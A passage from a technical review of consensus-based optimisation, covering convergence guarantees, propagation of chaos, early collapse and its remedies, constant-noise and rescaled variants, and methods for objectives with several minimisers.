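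### Polynomial cost and NP-hard problems

Fornasier and colleagues note that finding a global minimum is NP-hard in general, yet they describe the amount of computation their guarantee requires as polynomial. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for all its instances would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible. The two statements are compatible because they are about different quantities.

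For example, let a_1, …, a_d be whole numbers, and minimise

(a_1x_1 + … + a_dx_d)² + (x_1² − 1)² + … + (x_d² − 1)².

The lowest value is 0 exactly when each x_k can be set to 1 or −1 so that the weighted sum is zero. This is equivalent to dividing the coefficients into two groups with equal totals, a classic NP-hard problem. With 50 coefficients there are about 10¹⁵ patterns of signs. The theorem assumes a single minimiser, but flipping all the signs of a solution gives another solution. To satisfy the assumption, one would have to fix x_1 = 1 and rule out any further solutions.

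NP-hardness concerns how the required computation grows along such a family, as d and the numbers grow, whereas the polynomial bound applies to a single function, for which the computation grows like a power of 1/ε with the constants fixed. The constants α, C_N and C_h differ between members of the family and may grow exponentially with d, so they can account for the hardness.

Even for a single function, calling the bound on total computation polynomial in 1/ε assumes a fixed α, but the theorem requires a larger α for a smaller ε. If α grows as the theory prescribes and C_N is exponential in α, the bound is no longer polynomial in 1/ε.

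### Why older bounds worsened with time

Agents in a finite group affect one another through c, so they do not stay independent. Propagation of chaos means that this dependence fades as N grows, so any fixed number of agents that start out independent remain nearly independent. The name comes from probabilists' use of "chaos" for this kind of independence.

To measure the remaining dependence, let G be the mean squared distance between the agents and their twins, with time still continuous. It starts at zero. The agents then begin to deviate because they compute c from N positions instead of the whole distribution, which causes a squared error of order 1/N. Once they have deviated, their consensus point shifts as well, and this makes them deviate further. For some constants A and B,

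dG/dt ≤ A·G + B/N.

The solution of this inequality, known as Grönwall's inequality, is

G(t) ≤ (B / (A·N)) · (e^(At) − 1).

Haug observes that all the proofs for a finite period have constants that grow exponentially with the length of the period. For the recipe's run time of t = 9.15, the growth factor e^(At) is about 9,400 if A = 1 and 7 × 10¹⁹ if A = 5. The rate A depends on α, because sharper weights can make the weighted average c more sensitive to small movements of the agents.

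The mean-field error falls only if the run is long, but the bound on the finite-N error grows with running time. Greater accuracy therefore requires more agents, partly because it requires a longer run.

This growth is implausible for agents that gather, because they stop once they have all reached one point, and so do their twins. The finite group may stop at a slightly different point from the infinite one, but the difference stays constant after that.

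Gerber, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for Consensus-Based Optimization*, make this intuition precise. They split the pull toward c into a pull toward the plain mean m and a correction, c − m. The pull toward the mean does not amplify deviations between agents and twins. The correction can amplify them, but only in proportion to the spread of the two groups, which shrinks exponentially. This in effect replaces the constant A in the inequality with A·e^(−at) for some a > 0. The integral of A·e^(−at) over all time is A/a, so the amplification never exceeds e^(A/a). The resulting bound has the form C/N and holds at every time. With anisotropic noise, C does not depend on the dimension.

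### Bounds that hold for all times

Three other works also bound the error for unlimited time, by changing the method. Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhou (2025), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation of Chaos for Consensus-Based Optimization*, switch off the noise outside a bounded region. Choi, Lee and Song (2025), in *A Modified Consensus-Based Optimization Model*, add a constant to every agent's weight. *Consensus-Based Optimization Beyond Finite-Time Analysis* uses noise that never dies out. (Another group of results concerns the rescaled method.)

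| Work | Version of the method | What the all-time bound measures | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayraktar and colleagues | Noise vanishes outside a known region | Averages that ignore the group's location | Smooth f; x* in a known ball; noise exponentially small in α relative to the pull; continuous time |
| Gerber and colleagues | Unmodified | Distance of each agent from its twin | f bounded and of bounded steepness; noise exponentially small in α; continuous time |
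| Choi and colleagues | A floor under the weights; one random number per agent and step | Distance between the finite group and the infinite one | Strong pull relative to the noise, more so with a lower floor; slow rate in high dimensions; continuous time |
| *Beyond Finite-Time Analysis* | Noise of fixed size; c confined to a ball; shrinking steps | Distance of each agent from x* | Smooth f with at least quadratic growth everywhere; normal start; agents never fully agree |

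For the unmodified method with λ = 1 and anisotropic noise, the theorem of Gerber and colleagues allows very little noise. It requires, among other conditions, that σ be less than √2/(1 + e^(αR/2)), where R is again the range of f. For R = 1, this bound is 0.0095 at α = 10 and about 3 × 10⁻²² at α = 100. A run with so little noise is practically deterministic, and its agents can barely leave the region where they started.

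Bayraktar and colleagues impose a similar restriction through λ. Suppose that f(x*) = 0, f grows at least like |x − x*|², and the user knows a ball of radius 1 that contains x*. At α = 1 in one dimension, their condition requires λ to exceed about 66 million times σ². The condition also contains a fixed term without σ, but only the ratio of σ² to λ matters in continuous time, so the user can make that term negligible by measuring time in larger units, which raises λ and σ² by the same factor.

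Their bound covers only quantities that stay the same when the whole group shifts, such as its spread, so the theorem shows that the agents cluster but does not show where. They remark that the agents cluster at the global minimiser as N and the run time grow, but the theorem does not prove this.

Gerber and colleagues show that the mean squared distance between the point on which N agents agree and the point on which the infinite group agrees is at most C/N. This bound does not establish that the infinite group's point is close to x*. Over unlimited time, the available proof of that is the older one, which requires a start concentrated near x*. *Beyond Finite-Time Analysis* notes that, for the standard method, the long-run behaviour of the infinite group from a general start remains unknown.

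Choi and colleagues replace the weight e^(−αf(x)) with e^(−αf(x)) + b for some b > 0. The consensus point is then a mix of the usual c and the plain mean m. No agent's weight can fall below b, so the ratio between two weights stays bounded even if f has no upper limit. This keeps the consensus point from being too sensitive to small changes, but also makes it depend less on f.

How much the floor dilutes the information in the weights depends on its size, b. If the agents evenly cover the interval from −1 to 7 on the Rastrigin example, with α = 100, their average weight is 0.0031, compared with a weight of 1 for an agent at x*, where f(x*) = 0. A floor of b = 0.01 exceeds this average and moves the consensus point from about 0 to 2.3. To keep the shift down to 0.03, b must be at most 0.00003. Agreement in mean square requires λ > (1 + 1/b)σ² in this case, so with λ = 1 the noise strength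 σ must stay below 0.0056. The bound for all times requires an even stronger pull.

The modified method also explores less effectively. A single random number multiplies an agent's whole displacement from c, so the agent moves only along the line through itself and c. Three agents in ten dimensions would never leave the plane through their starting points.

The November 2026 version contains another theorem, which does not need the strong pull and shows that the agents locate x*. For any λ > σ², any target radius and any failure probability, there are values of α, b and N for which all agents converge to one common point within that radius of x*, with at most that probability of failure. The initial distribution must have full support, and f must curve upward in every direction at x*. The proof first shows that the infinite group comes close to x* within a finite time, then that a large enough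 finite group follows it for that long, and finally that the upward curvature near x* keeps the agents there permanently. The finite group therefore has to follow the infinite one only for a limited time. The theorem does not specify how large N must be.

*Beyond Finite-Time Analysis* avoids exponential growth in another way. It divides the run into blocks of equal length. Within each block the finite group may drift from the infinite one by a Grönwall factor, but the infinite group also contracts toward x* over the block. From one block to the next, the mean squared distance from x* obeys

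new error ≤ ½ · old error + C/α + (error from N and h).

Each block halves the error carried over from earlier blocks, so the total error is at most twice the remaining terms. The comparison restarts with each block, so the Grönwall factor never covers more than one block.

The group contracts because its noise has the fixed variance γ/α per coordinate, which keeps it close to a normal distribution around some mean m. The consensus point of such a group is, up to an error of order 1/α, the minimiser of

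f(x) + |x − m|² / (2γ).

If γ is large, the second term is too weak to keep this minimiser in a distant valley, so the minimiser lies close to x* and the mean moves there too.

For the Rastrigin example with a start centred at 5, and c confined to within 5 of the origin, a γ slightly above 50 meets the conditions in the proof. The final mean squared distance in the infinite group is then at most about 300/α, so guaranteeing 0.01 takes an α of roughly 30,000. This is again large, but the noise strength now falls only like 1/√α, a far milder restriction than an exponential one.

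In both modified methods that measure distances between whole groups, the rate in N is slower in high dimensions. Even N independent draws from a distribution represent it poorly in many dimensions, with a mean squared distance of order N^(−2/d) when d exceeds 4. In ten dimensions, reducing this distance tenfold takes 100,000 times as many agents. Choi and colleagues' bound includes this term. *Beyond Finite-Time Analysis* gives the same rate in its introduction for six or more dimensions, but its formal theorem gives the faster rate N^(−1/3) for these dimensions. The slow rate does not apply to the point on which Choi and colleagues' agents agree, because measuring its error requires comparing only two points, not two distributions.

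### Guarantees for the best agent

A much simpler guarantee holds if all agents follow the single best one instead of a weighted average. The best agent then stays where it is until another agent finds a lower value, as in the random-batch experiments. The final value therefore cannot be higher than the best starting value, whatever the values of λ, σ and h and however long the run.

In the Rastrigin example, an agent whose starting point is drawn uniformly between −1 and 7 has about a 0.35 per cent chance of starting within 0.014 of x*, where f is at most 0.01. With 1,305 agents, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one starts that close. If one does, the best agent at the end of the run has a squared distance from x* of at most 0.01, by the same argument as for the grid.

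This guarantee depends only on the starting sample, so it also holds for random guessing, and the number of agents required again grows exponentially with d. The best-agent variant from the first section depends on the starting sample in a similar way. A program that follows the weighted average can get the same protection by recording the best point it has evaluated and returning that point if the objective is lower there than at c.

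When the noise never dies out, the best agent can also do better than the group. *Beyond Finite-Time Analysis* proves that, for a fixed and sufficiently large α, the best agent's expected distance from x* after enough rounds tends to zero as N grows. The agents remain scattered around a centre close to x*, and with enough of them, one is likely to lie very near x* itself. The late stage of the run resembles random search in a small neighbourhood of x*. Agents whose noise vanishes lose this benefit because they all end at the same point, which for a fixed α is generally some distance from x*.

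## Agreement reached too early, and how to prevent it

With few agents, the most common failure is early collapse, where the group gathers at a poor point before any agent has found the region around x*. The standard noise fades near c, so the group becomes less able to search elsewhere as it draws together.

### How quickly the way out closes

Take a single coordinate and suppose that c stays fixed. In continuous time, the logarithm of an agent's distance from c drifts downward at the rate λ + σ²/2 and fluctuates with strength σ. For an agent now at distance y, a standard result on Brownian motion gives the chance that it ever gets as far as a larger distance B:

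(y/B)^(1 + 2λ/σ²).

The exponent is 9 when λ = 1 and σ = 0.5. Suppose the agents in the Rastrigin example have gathered around the local minimiser at 1.96. An agent to the left of c must get 0.72 away from it, below about 1.24, to find a lower value. An agent 0.36 away has a 1 in 512 chance of ever getting that far. At 0.1 away, the chance is about 2 in 100 million, so a group of 100 agents all within 0.1 of c will almost certainly never leave. Most of the searching therefore happens early, while the group is still spread out, and a group with few agents makes few attempts in that time.

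### The run that ends at x = 5

In the one-dimensional run of Fornasier and colleagues, the agents collapsed too early and settled at x = 5 instead of at the minimiser 0. With noise of constant size, the agents in the same setting gathered around 0.

*Faithful global convergence for the rescaled Consensus-Based Optimization* gives all the settings for a similar run, so we can trace what happens. The objective is a Rastrigin function with its global minimiser at 1 and ripples four times as high as in the example used so far. The 100 agents start spread evenly between 2 and 5, with λ = 1, σ = 0.5, h = 0.01 and α = 10¹⁵. Such a large α puts c at the best agent, which then does not move. This is almost always the leftmost agent, typically near 2.03, because f rises just after 2 and no later valley is as low. Every other agent is to its right, where f is higher, and would need a random number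 below −19.8 to jump past it. So c never moves, and the whole group ends where its leftmost member started, whatever random numbers are drawn after the initial sample.

If all the agents in Fornasier and colleagues' run started to the right of 5, the same mechanism would explain why they stopped there.

*Regularity and positivity of solutions of the Consensus-Based Optimization equation* excludes one dimension from its proof of full support because agents there cannot go around the weighted average c. Sun's later extension to one dimension relies on c lying strictly between the outermost agents. With 100 agents and α = 10¹⁵, c coincides with an outermost agent, so Sun's argument does not apply.

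In higher dimensions, agents can go around c, but this helps a small group very little. With isotropic noise in two dimensions, the exponent in the formula above falls only from 9 to 8. An agent 0.1 from c then has a chance of about 1.4 in 10 million of ever getting 0.72 away from it, and it must also go in the right direction. With anisotropic noise, the one-dimensional barrier exists in each coordinate, although the best agent is rarely the outermost in all of them.

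### Signs to watch during a run

Four quantities are cheap to record.

| Sign | After success | After early collapse | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the agents | Goes to zero | Goes to zero | Nothing about correctness |
| Effective number of agents, at a fixed α | Rises toward N | Rises toward N | Nothing about correctness |
| Best value found so far | Stops falling | Stops falling | Failure, if it is clearly below f(c); success, if it reaches a known lower bound |
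| Final values of repeated runs | Equal | Equal or different | Failure of the worse runs, if the values differ |

The effective number is still useful as an early warning. If it is close to 1 while the agents are far apart, one agent is steering the group before the others have had much time to search. At α = 10¹⁵ it is nearly always 1, so it is not useful as a warning there.

The best value found is more informative when the user knows a lower bound on f. A fitting error, for instance, cannot be negative, so a value near zero must be close to the minimum. Without such a bound, a best value that has stopped falling could mean either that the group has found a minimiser or that it has agreed too early. But if the program has recorded a point where f is clearly lower than at c, the group has certainly gathered in the wrong place.

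Repeated runs can expose a failure but cannot rule one out, because they may all fail for the same reason. In many repeats of the run from [2, 5], about 97 per cent would end between 2 and 2.1, close to one another but all wrong. Starting the repeats from different regions is a better check. So is sampling new points at several distances from the final c, since any point with a lower objective value than c proves that the run failed.

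### Noise of constant size

The most direct repair replaces the factor |x − c| in the noise with a constant δ:

x ← x − λh(x − c) + δ√h z.

The agents now keep moving even when they are all close to c. In each coordinate, the pull reduces their variance at the rate 2λ and the noise adds δ² per unit of time, so the variance settles at δ²/(2λ). In the Rastrigin example with λ = 1 and δ = 1, the standard deviation is 0.71. If the group is centred at the local minimiser 1.96, about one agent in eight is then at a point where the function is lower than at 1.96, compared with practically none under the standard noise.

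For an infinite group and a sufficiently large α, Fornasier and colleagues prove that the agents approach one normal distribution exponentially fast. The start need not include x*, though the α required depends on the start. The centre μ of the final distribution has to satisfy an equation:

μ = the consensus point of a normal distribution centred at μ with variance δ²/(2λ).

A normal distribution of agents covers the whole space, so a large α brings its consensus point close to x* even when its centre is elsewhere. A centre at a poor local minimiser therefore does not satisfy the equation, and the group moves away from it.

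They also show that, over a finite time, the relative entropy, which measures how far the agents' distribution is from a normal distribution centred at x*, falls at a rate just below λ. This rate doesn't depend on δ or the number of dimensions, d, whereas the standard method's rate, 2λ − dσ², decreases as d grows.

The drawback is that the agents never agree. Their mean squared distance from the centre stays at dδ²/(2λ), so the user has to return c or the agents' mean instead of an arbitrary agent's position. In high dimensions, a finite group also places few agents near x*. With a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate and d = 10, only about 7 agents in 100,000 lie within 0.5 of the centre in every coordinate. A smaller δ gives a more precise answer but makes it harder for the agents to leave a poor local minimum.

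The spread also loses its meaning as a sign of progress. Every agent feels the same pull toward c, so c cancels when one subtracts the group's mean. Fornasier and colleagues use this to derive the expected variance in each coordinate for any number of agents:

v(t) = v(0)e^(−2λt) + (δ²/(2λ))(1 − e^(−2λt)).

The formula does not include the objective, so a group has the same expected spread around a poor point as around x*. A user can therefore compare a run with the formula only to check whether the time step is small enough.

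### Freezing the consensus point so that large steps stay stable

With constant noise, the ordinary update distorts the variance when h is large. In each round it multiplies the deviations from the mean by 1 − λh and adds a variance of δ²h. The variance therefore settles at

(δ²/(2λ)) / (1 − λh/2).

For λ = 1, this is 5 per cent too high at h = 0.1, a third too high at h = 0.5 and twice the correct value at h = 1. For h ≥ 2, it grows without limit.

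Consensus freezing avoids the distortion. It holds c fixed for a time h and uses the exact solution of the equation of motion over that time:

x ← c + e^(−λh)(x − c) + √((δ²/(2λ))(1 − e^(−2λh))) z.

This update takes no more evaluations of f than the ordinary one, which also computes c once a round. The variance settles at δ²/(2λ) for every h. When λh is large, e^(−λh) is nearly zero, so the update redraws the whole group around c each round, and in this limit the method becomes an evolution strategy.

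Freezing by itself does not prevent early collapse. The constant noise does that, and freezing lets the user take larger steps with it.

Fornasier and colleagues compared the two updates on the Ackley function in five dimensions. They used 5,000 agents, λ = 1, δ = 1.41 and α = 10¹⁵, and started the agents in a box from 5 to 7 in every coordinate, away from the minimiser at 0. They varied h from 0.01 to 100 and averaged the number of rounds over ten runs. To avoid favouring the new scheme, they had tuned δ for the ordinary update at h = 0.1.

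For small step sizes h, the ordinary update and consensus freezing behaved alike, and larger steps reduced the number of rounds. From about h = 0.1, the ordinary update's variance after 500 rounds exceeded its theoretical value, as the formula predicts. The ordinary update performed worse as h approached 1 and stopped converging for larger steps. Consensus freezing converged for every h tested and needed fewer rounds as h grew.

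The numbers of rounds are hard to reconcile with the stated settings. A run ended once c had stayed within 0.1 of the minimiser for ten consecutive rounds. At α = 10¹⁵, c is the best agent's position. Even when the group is centred exactly on the minimiser, the chance that any of the 5,000 agents lies within 0.1 of it is only about 0.3 per cent in a given round. A run could realistically meet the stopping rule with a much smaller α, because c would then be an average over many agents. This discrepancy does not affect the contrast in stability, because the variance formula contains neither f nor α.

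The guarantee for a finite group has no term for the time step. After K rounds, the mean squared distance between the agents' average position and x* is at most

3 · (C(K)/N + S/N + (C_α γ^K + ε_α)²)

if the starting distribution has a finite sixth moment.

- C(K)/N bounds the difference between the finite and the infinite group. Haug proved this part. The constant C(K) may grow exponentially with the number of rounds.
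- S/N is the sampling error of an average over N agents.
- C_α γ^K is the distance the infinite group still has to travel, where γ can be any number between e^(−λh) and 1 if α is large enough.
- ε_α is the distance between the centre of the final distribution and x*, which vanishes as α grows.

Large steps help because they reduce K. Ignoring constants, if γ is close to e^(−λh), ten rounds with λh = 1 achieve as much as 100 rounds with λh = 0.1. Fornasier and colleagues did not compare the scheme with other optimisers on benchmark problems. They expect it to perform poorly on hard problems in many dimensions because its noise is isotropic.

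### Rescaling the consensus point

The rescaled method moves each agent toward κc, with κ between 0 and 1. In coordinate k, the update is

x_k ← x_k − λh(x_k − κc_k) + σ√h (δ + |x_k − κc_k|) z_k.

The factor κ adds a pull toward the origin. This pull has no basis in the problem, since the origin depends only on the choice of coordinates. If x* is elsewhere, the agents seem to be moving toward the wrong point.

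The agents do gather away from x*, because once the group has settled, its mean m no longer changes, so m = κc. *Faithful global convergence for the rescaled Consensus-Based Optimization* therefore does not treat the agents' positions as the output. In an infinite group, both c and m/κ tend to x* as first the time and then α go to infinity. The noise keeps agents everywhere, so the weights can pick out x* even though the group is centred at κx*. The factor κ is included to leave only one resting distribution, which makes the long-run proof possible.

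This answer is sound for an infinite group, but a finite group has to sample x* from a cloud centred elsewhere. In the test on the interval from 2 to 5, the successful settings were κ = 0.01, δ = 5 and σ = 0.5. The agents then form a cloud around 0.01 with a standard deviation of roughly 2.5, wide enough to cover the minimiser at 1. If the minimiser were at 20, a group of 100 would almost never sample its neighbourhood, and c would hardly shift the cloud, because the agents respond to only a hundredth of it. Dividing the mean by κ does not solve this for a small group, because the mean of 100 such agents has a standard error of about 0.25, which the division increases to 25.

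Two other runs in the same test help separate the effects of κ and δ. With κ = 1 and δ = 5, which leaves out the rescaling, the agents also found the global minimiser, so the permanent noise was enough. They found it with κ = 0.99 and δ = 0 too, but drift toward the origin may have helped. A group gathered at a point p drifts toward the origin at the rate λ(1 − κ)p, whatever the objective. Over the run's 100 units of time, this drift alone would take a group from 2 to 0.74, past the minimiser at 1. Starting the agents between the origin and the minimiser would be a harder test, because the drift would then move them away from the minimiser.

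For a version with δ = 1/α, Huang and Kouhkouh also require a small κ and λ > 8σ², so with λ = 1 the noise strength σ must stay below 0.35. Anyone using the method should at least place the origin at the best available guess for x*.

### Memory of personal bests

Another repair gives each agent a memory of its own path. Totzeck and Wolfram introduced it in 2020, using a weighted average over all the positions an agent has visited:

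p = ∫ x(r)e^(−αf(x(r))) dr / ∫ e^(−αf(x(r))) dr,

where both integrals run over the time since the start. For large α, p is close to the best point on the path. In its simplest form, the method adds a second pull, −μh(x − p), to the standard update. A program needs only two running sums for each agent and no extra evaluations of f.

The second pull delays collapse. If c and p stay fixed, the agent's average position tends to (λc + μp)/(λ + μ), which differs from c as long as p does. The distance from c then stays positive, and so does the noise. An agent that once passed through a good valley is also likely to return there. But memory contains only points that agents have visited, so it would not have helped the run from [2, 5].

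A moderate α can also give little weight to a good point that an agent visited only briefly. If an agent spent one of 1,000 rounds at a good point and the rest at points whose values were higher by Δ, the good point has more than half the weight only if αΔ exceeds 6.9.

Huang and Kouhkouh prove a guarantee for the extreme case in which a single agent replaces the group and takes p as its consensus point. With the rescaling, permanent noise and the same conditions on λ, σ and κ, the share of time that the agent spends in each region approaches the resting distribution of the infinite rescaled group. The expected squared distance between the two distributions falls at least as fast as t^(−ε), but the proof gives an ε of at most 1/(3(d + 2)). Halving the bound therefore takes at least 512 times as long in one dimension and about 7 × 10¹⁰ times as long in ten. A single agent needs fewer evaluations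 than a group in each round, but the guarantee does not show that it needs fewer over the whole run.

### Restarts and heuristics for few agents

The simplest remedy is to run the method several times from new random starts and keep the result with the lowest value of f. In Ko and colleagues' ten-dimensional test, a single batch of 100 agents succeeded in 11.7 per cent of runs. At that rate, 37 runs give about a 99 per cent chance of at least one success, but take 37 times as much computation as a single run. When a single run has practically no chance of success, as with the start on [2, 5], restarts help only if the user also changes the starting region.

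Beddrich, Chenchene and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Consensus-Based Optimization and Numerical Heuristics for the Few Particle Regime*, try to get more out of a single run. They raise α linearly, by default to 10⁹, and add two changes to the method with anisotropic noise:

- They set σ = 5√(2λ), five times the limit in the convergence theorem.
- After each move, they project the agents onto a ball around c. Its radius is γ times the largest distance of any agent from c before the move, with γ at most 1.

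The strong noise lets agents escape for longer. With λ = 1, σ is 7.07, and the exponent in the escape formula falls from 9 to 1.04. An agent 0.1 from a fixed c then has about a 13 per cent chance of ever getting 0.72 away. At h = 0.01, an agent also jumps across c in a given coordinate in about 8 per cent of rounds, so c is no longer a barrier in one dimension. The typical agent still approaches c, but a few agents travel very far.

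The ball brings those agents back, but it also limits how long they can search. If c stays fixed, the agents' largest distance from c falls at least a hundredfold in 90 rounds with γ = 0.95, and in seven rounds with γ = 0.5. The agents then gather around c whether or not it is near x*. This probably explains why Beddrich and colleagues got poor results with γ below 0.5. With γ of at least 0.5, they saw no case in which the projection made convergence worse, and in some cases it made convergence much faster.

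With both changes and γ = 0.95, their method minimised the Rastrigin function in 100 dimensions, which the paper describes as a first for consensus-based optimisation. They ran it 20 times on a bounded domain and also tested it without constraints. The agents' starting positions made the problem easier than most with 100 dimensions. Each starting coordinate came from a normal distribution with mean 0.512 and variance 10, which covers the minimiser's value of 0 well. The bounded domain limited every coordinate to between 0 and 11.24, and the program moved any agent outside it to the nearest allowed point. About 44 per cent of the starting coordinates were negative, so the program set them to exactly 0, the correct value. The unconstrained runs are stronger evidence because they did not have this advantage.

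The standard Rastrigin function also suits anisotropic noise because it is a sum of terms that each depend on one coordinate. Beddrich and colleagues saw signs of a bias towards the coordinate axes when they cut two holes into a ball-shaped domain. The method did very well when the holes lay along a coordinate axis, but clearly less well when they lay along a diagonal. The researchers suggest adapting the noise directions to the problem, and say that a theory for their heuristics is still an open problem.

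Their last application does fit the noise to the problem. The unknown is a function on an interval that minimises an energy with many local minima. They first solve the problem on a grid of four elements, then on grids of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, starting each new run from the agents' final positions in the previous one. The noise has the same resolution as the current grid, so early runs change the function's overall shape and later runs change its details. With 2,540 agents and 1,500 rounds in total, the method found the minimiser of the 127-dimensional problem on the finest grid. That many agents could not have covered 127 dimensions at random, but the coarsest problem, where they start, has only three unknowns.

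## Objectives with several minimisers and agents with different objectives

The standard convergence theorem assumes that f has a single global minimiser. If f has two, the consensus point can lie between them, where f may be high.

### Two equally good points

Fornasier and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with the double well f(x) = (x² − 1)². Its minimisers are −1 and 1, where it is 0, and it rises to a peak of 1 between them at x = 0. Suppose an infinite group starts from a distribution symmetric about 0. Agents at x and −x have equal weights, so c is 0 for every α. The pull and the noise then act equally on both sides, so the distribution stays symmetric and c stays at 0. Under the standard update with 2λ > σ², all the agents therefore gather on the peak. With noise of constant size, a normal distribution centred on the peak is a resting distribution for every α.

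A finite group is almost never exactly symmetric, and a small imbalance can determine the outcome. Suppose there is no noise, and 52 of 100 agents start at 1 and 48 at −1. All agents start with the same value of f, so c starts at 0.04 for every α, and both clusters begin to climb toward the peak. The left cluster is farther from c, so it moves faster, climbs higher and loses weight. At α = 10,000, this loss of weight determines the outcome before the right cluster has moved by 0.02, and all agents end up close to 1. At α = 1, the weights change too little, and the clusters meet at about 0.07, almost on the peak. Over many runs with a large α and a symmetric starting distribution, the agents end up near each minimiser half the time.

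Fornasier and colleagues state that with constant noise, too, the consensus point of a finite group converges to −1 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. This is a good description only when the noise is weak. Write s² = δ²/(2λ) for the variance at which the group settles, and m for its centre. For large α, nearly all the weight lies at −1 and 1, divided in proportion to the density of agents there, so the infinite group has

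c = tanh(m/s²).

At rest, the group's mean m equals the weighted average c. With λ = 1 and δ = 1, the solutions are m = 0 and m ≈ ±0.957. The group leaves 0 after any small disturbance and settles near one of the minimisers. But if δ is 1.41 or more, 0 is the only solution, and the group returns to the peak there even after a disturbance. In a large finite group with a very large α, c is the position of the best agent, and it then keeps switching between the two wells while m stays near 0. The best point found is therefore a better output than the mean.

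### Why convex sets cause no trouble

The Laplace principle does not need a unique minimiser. For large α, nearly all the weight lies on agents close to the set M of global minimisers, provided there are agents there. If M is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, then an average of points near M is also near M. The consensus point c therefore approaches M as α grows, and by continuity f(c) approaches the minimum. For the double well, M consists of −1 and 1, so it is not convex. The argument then shows only that c approaches the interval from −1 to 1, which is the smallest convex set containing both minimisers and includes the peak.

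Fornasier and colleagues prove this for constant noise. For large α there is at least one resting distribution whose consensus point approaches the smallest convex set containing M. For a single minimiser, they also proved that there is only one such distribution and that the agents approach it, but this part of the proof fails with several minimisers. It relied on c hardly moving when the group's centre moves. The rate at which c moves with the centre is the variance of the weighted distribution divided by s². As α grows, that variance tends to 0 with one minimiser, but it tends to 1 in the double well with the centre at 0.

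Convex sets of minimisers are common. If f measures how badly x satisfies a system of linear equations, and there are fewer equations than unknowns, the solutions form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set. Non-convex sets arise when a problem has a symmetry, for example when swapping two parts of a design leaves it equally good.

### When only one of the minimisers is wanted

Even if c reaches a convex M, the user may want a particular point in it. *MirrorCBO* presents a method for finding sparse solutions, in which many coordinates are exactly zero. Each agent has a hidden position that moves and an actual position computed from it. A coordinate of the actual position is zero while the corresponding hidden coordinate is between −1 and 1. In one two-dimensional test, the minimisers form a line, and the target is the sparse point (0.5, 0).

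The paper describes a run that failed because two clusters formed. One, near (0.45, 0.1), was on the line of minimisers but not sparse. The other, near (0.45, 0), was sparse but had a higher value of f. The consensus point therefore lay close to the non-sparse cluster. Since both clusters had nearly the same first coordinate, the pull towards it acted almost entirely on the second. This slowly moved the sparse agents' hidden positions up, out of the range in which the second coordinate is zero, when they needed to move right to reach (0.5, 0). The noise was too weak to move the agents in the non-sparse cluster, and the group tended to collapse there. This failure can't be detected from the final value of f, which is as low as at the sparse solution.

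### A separate average for each agent

To find several minimisers in one run, the group must be able to split. Bungert, Roith and Wacker (2022), in *Polarized consensus-based dynamics for optimization and sampling*, give each agent its own consensus point, in which nearby agents count for more. An agent at x moves toward

c(x) = Σ_j k(x, x_j) e^(−αf(x_j)) x_j / Σ_j k(x, x_j) e^(−αf(x_j)),

where the sums run over all agents and the kernel k is a factor that falls with distance. Their main choice is

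k(x, y) = e^(−|x − y|²/(2ℓ²)).

The kernel width ℓ sets how far away other agents can be and still count towards the average c(x). The noise is proportional to |x − c(x)|, so it too differs between agents. If ℓ is infinite, k equals 1 everywhere and the method is the standard one. With a constant f, no noise, and a k that is 1 within a fixed distance and 0 beyond it, the method becomes a known model of opinion formation in which people listen only to those whose views are close to their own.

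In the double well, two tight clusters of equal size start at −1 and 1 with no noise. Their values of f stay equal as they move, so α has no effect and only the kernel can keep them apart. The table shows how well the kernel does this for λ = 1.

| Kernel width ℓ | Weight of a distant agent relative to a near one | Target of the agents at −1 | Time until the clusters are half as far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
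| 0.5 | 0.0003 | −0.999 | 109 |
| 1 | 0.14 | −0.76 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.61 | −0.24 | 0.80 |
| infinite | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |

The clusters always creep toward each other in this example, but at ℓ = 0.5 they barely move in a run of ordinary length. Real clusters have some width, and at large α the agents closest to the minimiser help hold the clusters in place.

A kernel that is too narrow causes the opposite problem. If ℓ = 0.1 and an agent's nearest neighbour is 1 away, the kernel reduces the neighbour's weight by a factor of e⁵⁰. At α = 1, f would have to be 50 lower at the neighbour than at the agent for the two to have equal weight. The agent's consensus point is effectively its own position, so its pull and noise vanish and it stays where it started.

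Bungert and colleagues measured both effects on a two-dimensional product of three Ackley functions, which has three global minimisers. They used α = 1, σ = 1 and 1,000 rounds with h = 0.01, and repeated each setting 100 times. They counted a minimiser as found if some agent's consensus point ended within 0.25 of it in every coordinate.

| Kernel width | 25 agents: found at least one | 25 agents: found all three | 200 agents: found at least two | 200 agents: found all three |
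|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 5% | 100% | 84% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| infinite | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The best width thus depends on the number of agents, because agents in a larger group are closer to their neighbours. A width of 1 was already too large, although the closest two minimisers are 3.6 apart. Agents lying between the minimisers early in the run probably linked the groups.

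In ten dimensions this version hardly ever found more than one minimiser, even with 400 agents. The schedule for α may be part of the reason. α started at 30 and rose by 1 per cent a round, reaching about 630,000 after 1,000 rounds. With α that large, a difference in f of less than 0.01 is enough to outweigh a kernel of width 0.1 between any two of the minimisers, so agents at one minimiser would leave it for another that happened to have a slightly better agent.

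### Fewer averages than agents

Separate averages are also expensive, since each of N agents has to weigh all N positions. Bungert and colleagues therefore propose a variant with a small, fixed number of cluster centres:

1. Give each agent random degrees of membership in the clusters, which add up to 1.
2. Strengthen the agent's largest membership relative to its others, and multiply each membership by the kernel between the agent and that cluster's centre.
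3. Compute each centre as an average of all agents, weighted by membership and by e^(−αf).
4. Move each agent toward the average of the centres, weighted by its own memberships.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat in every round. In ten dimensions with 400 agents, this variant found at least two minimisers in 89 to 96 per cent of runs and all three in 28 to 41 per cent, depending on the kernel width. It worked even with an infinite width, because step 2 separates the clusters without the kernel. But dividing a small group makes it less likely to find any minimiser. With 50 agents, the variant found at least one in 6 to 26 per cent of runs, compared with 32 per cent for a single average. In 30 dimensions with 1,600 agents, it found at least two in about half the runs and all three in at most 4 per cent.

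### What the proofs cover

Bungert and colleagues prove convergence only for an infinite group, in the limit of infinite α, with a kernel that narrows as α grows. An agent at x then moves toward the point y that minimises

f(y) + |x − y|²/(2ℓ²).

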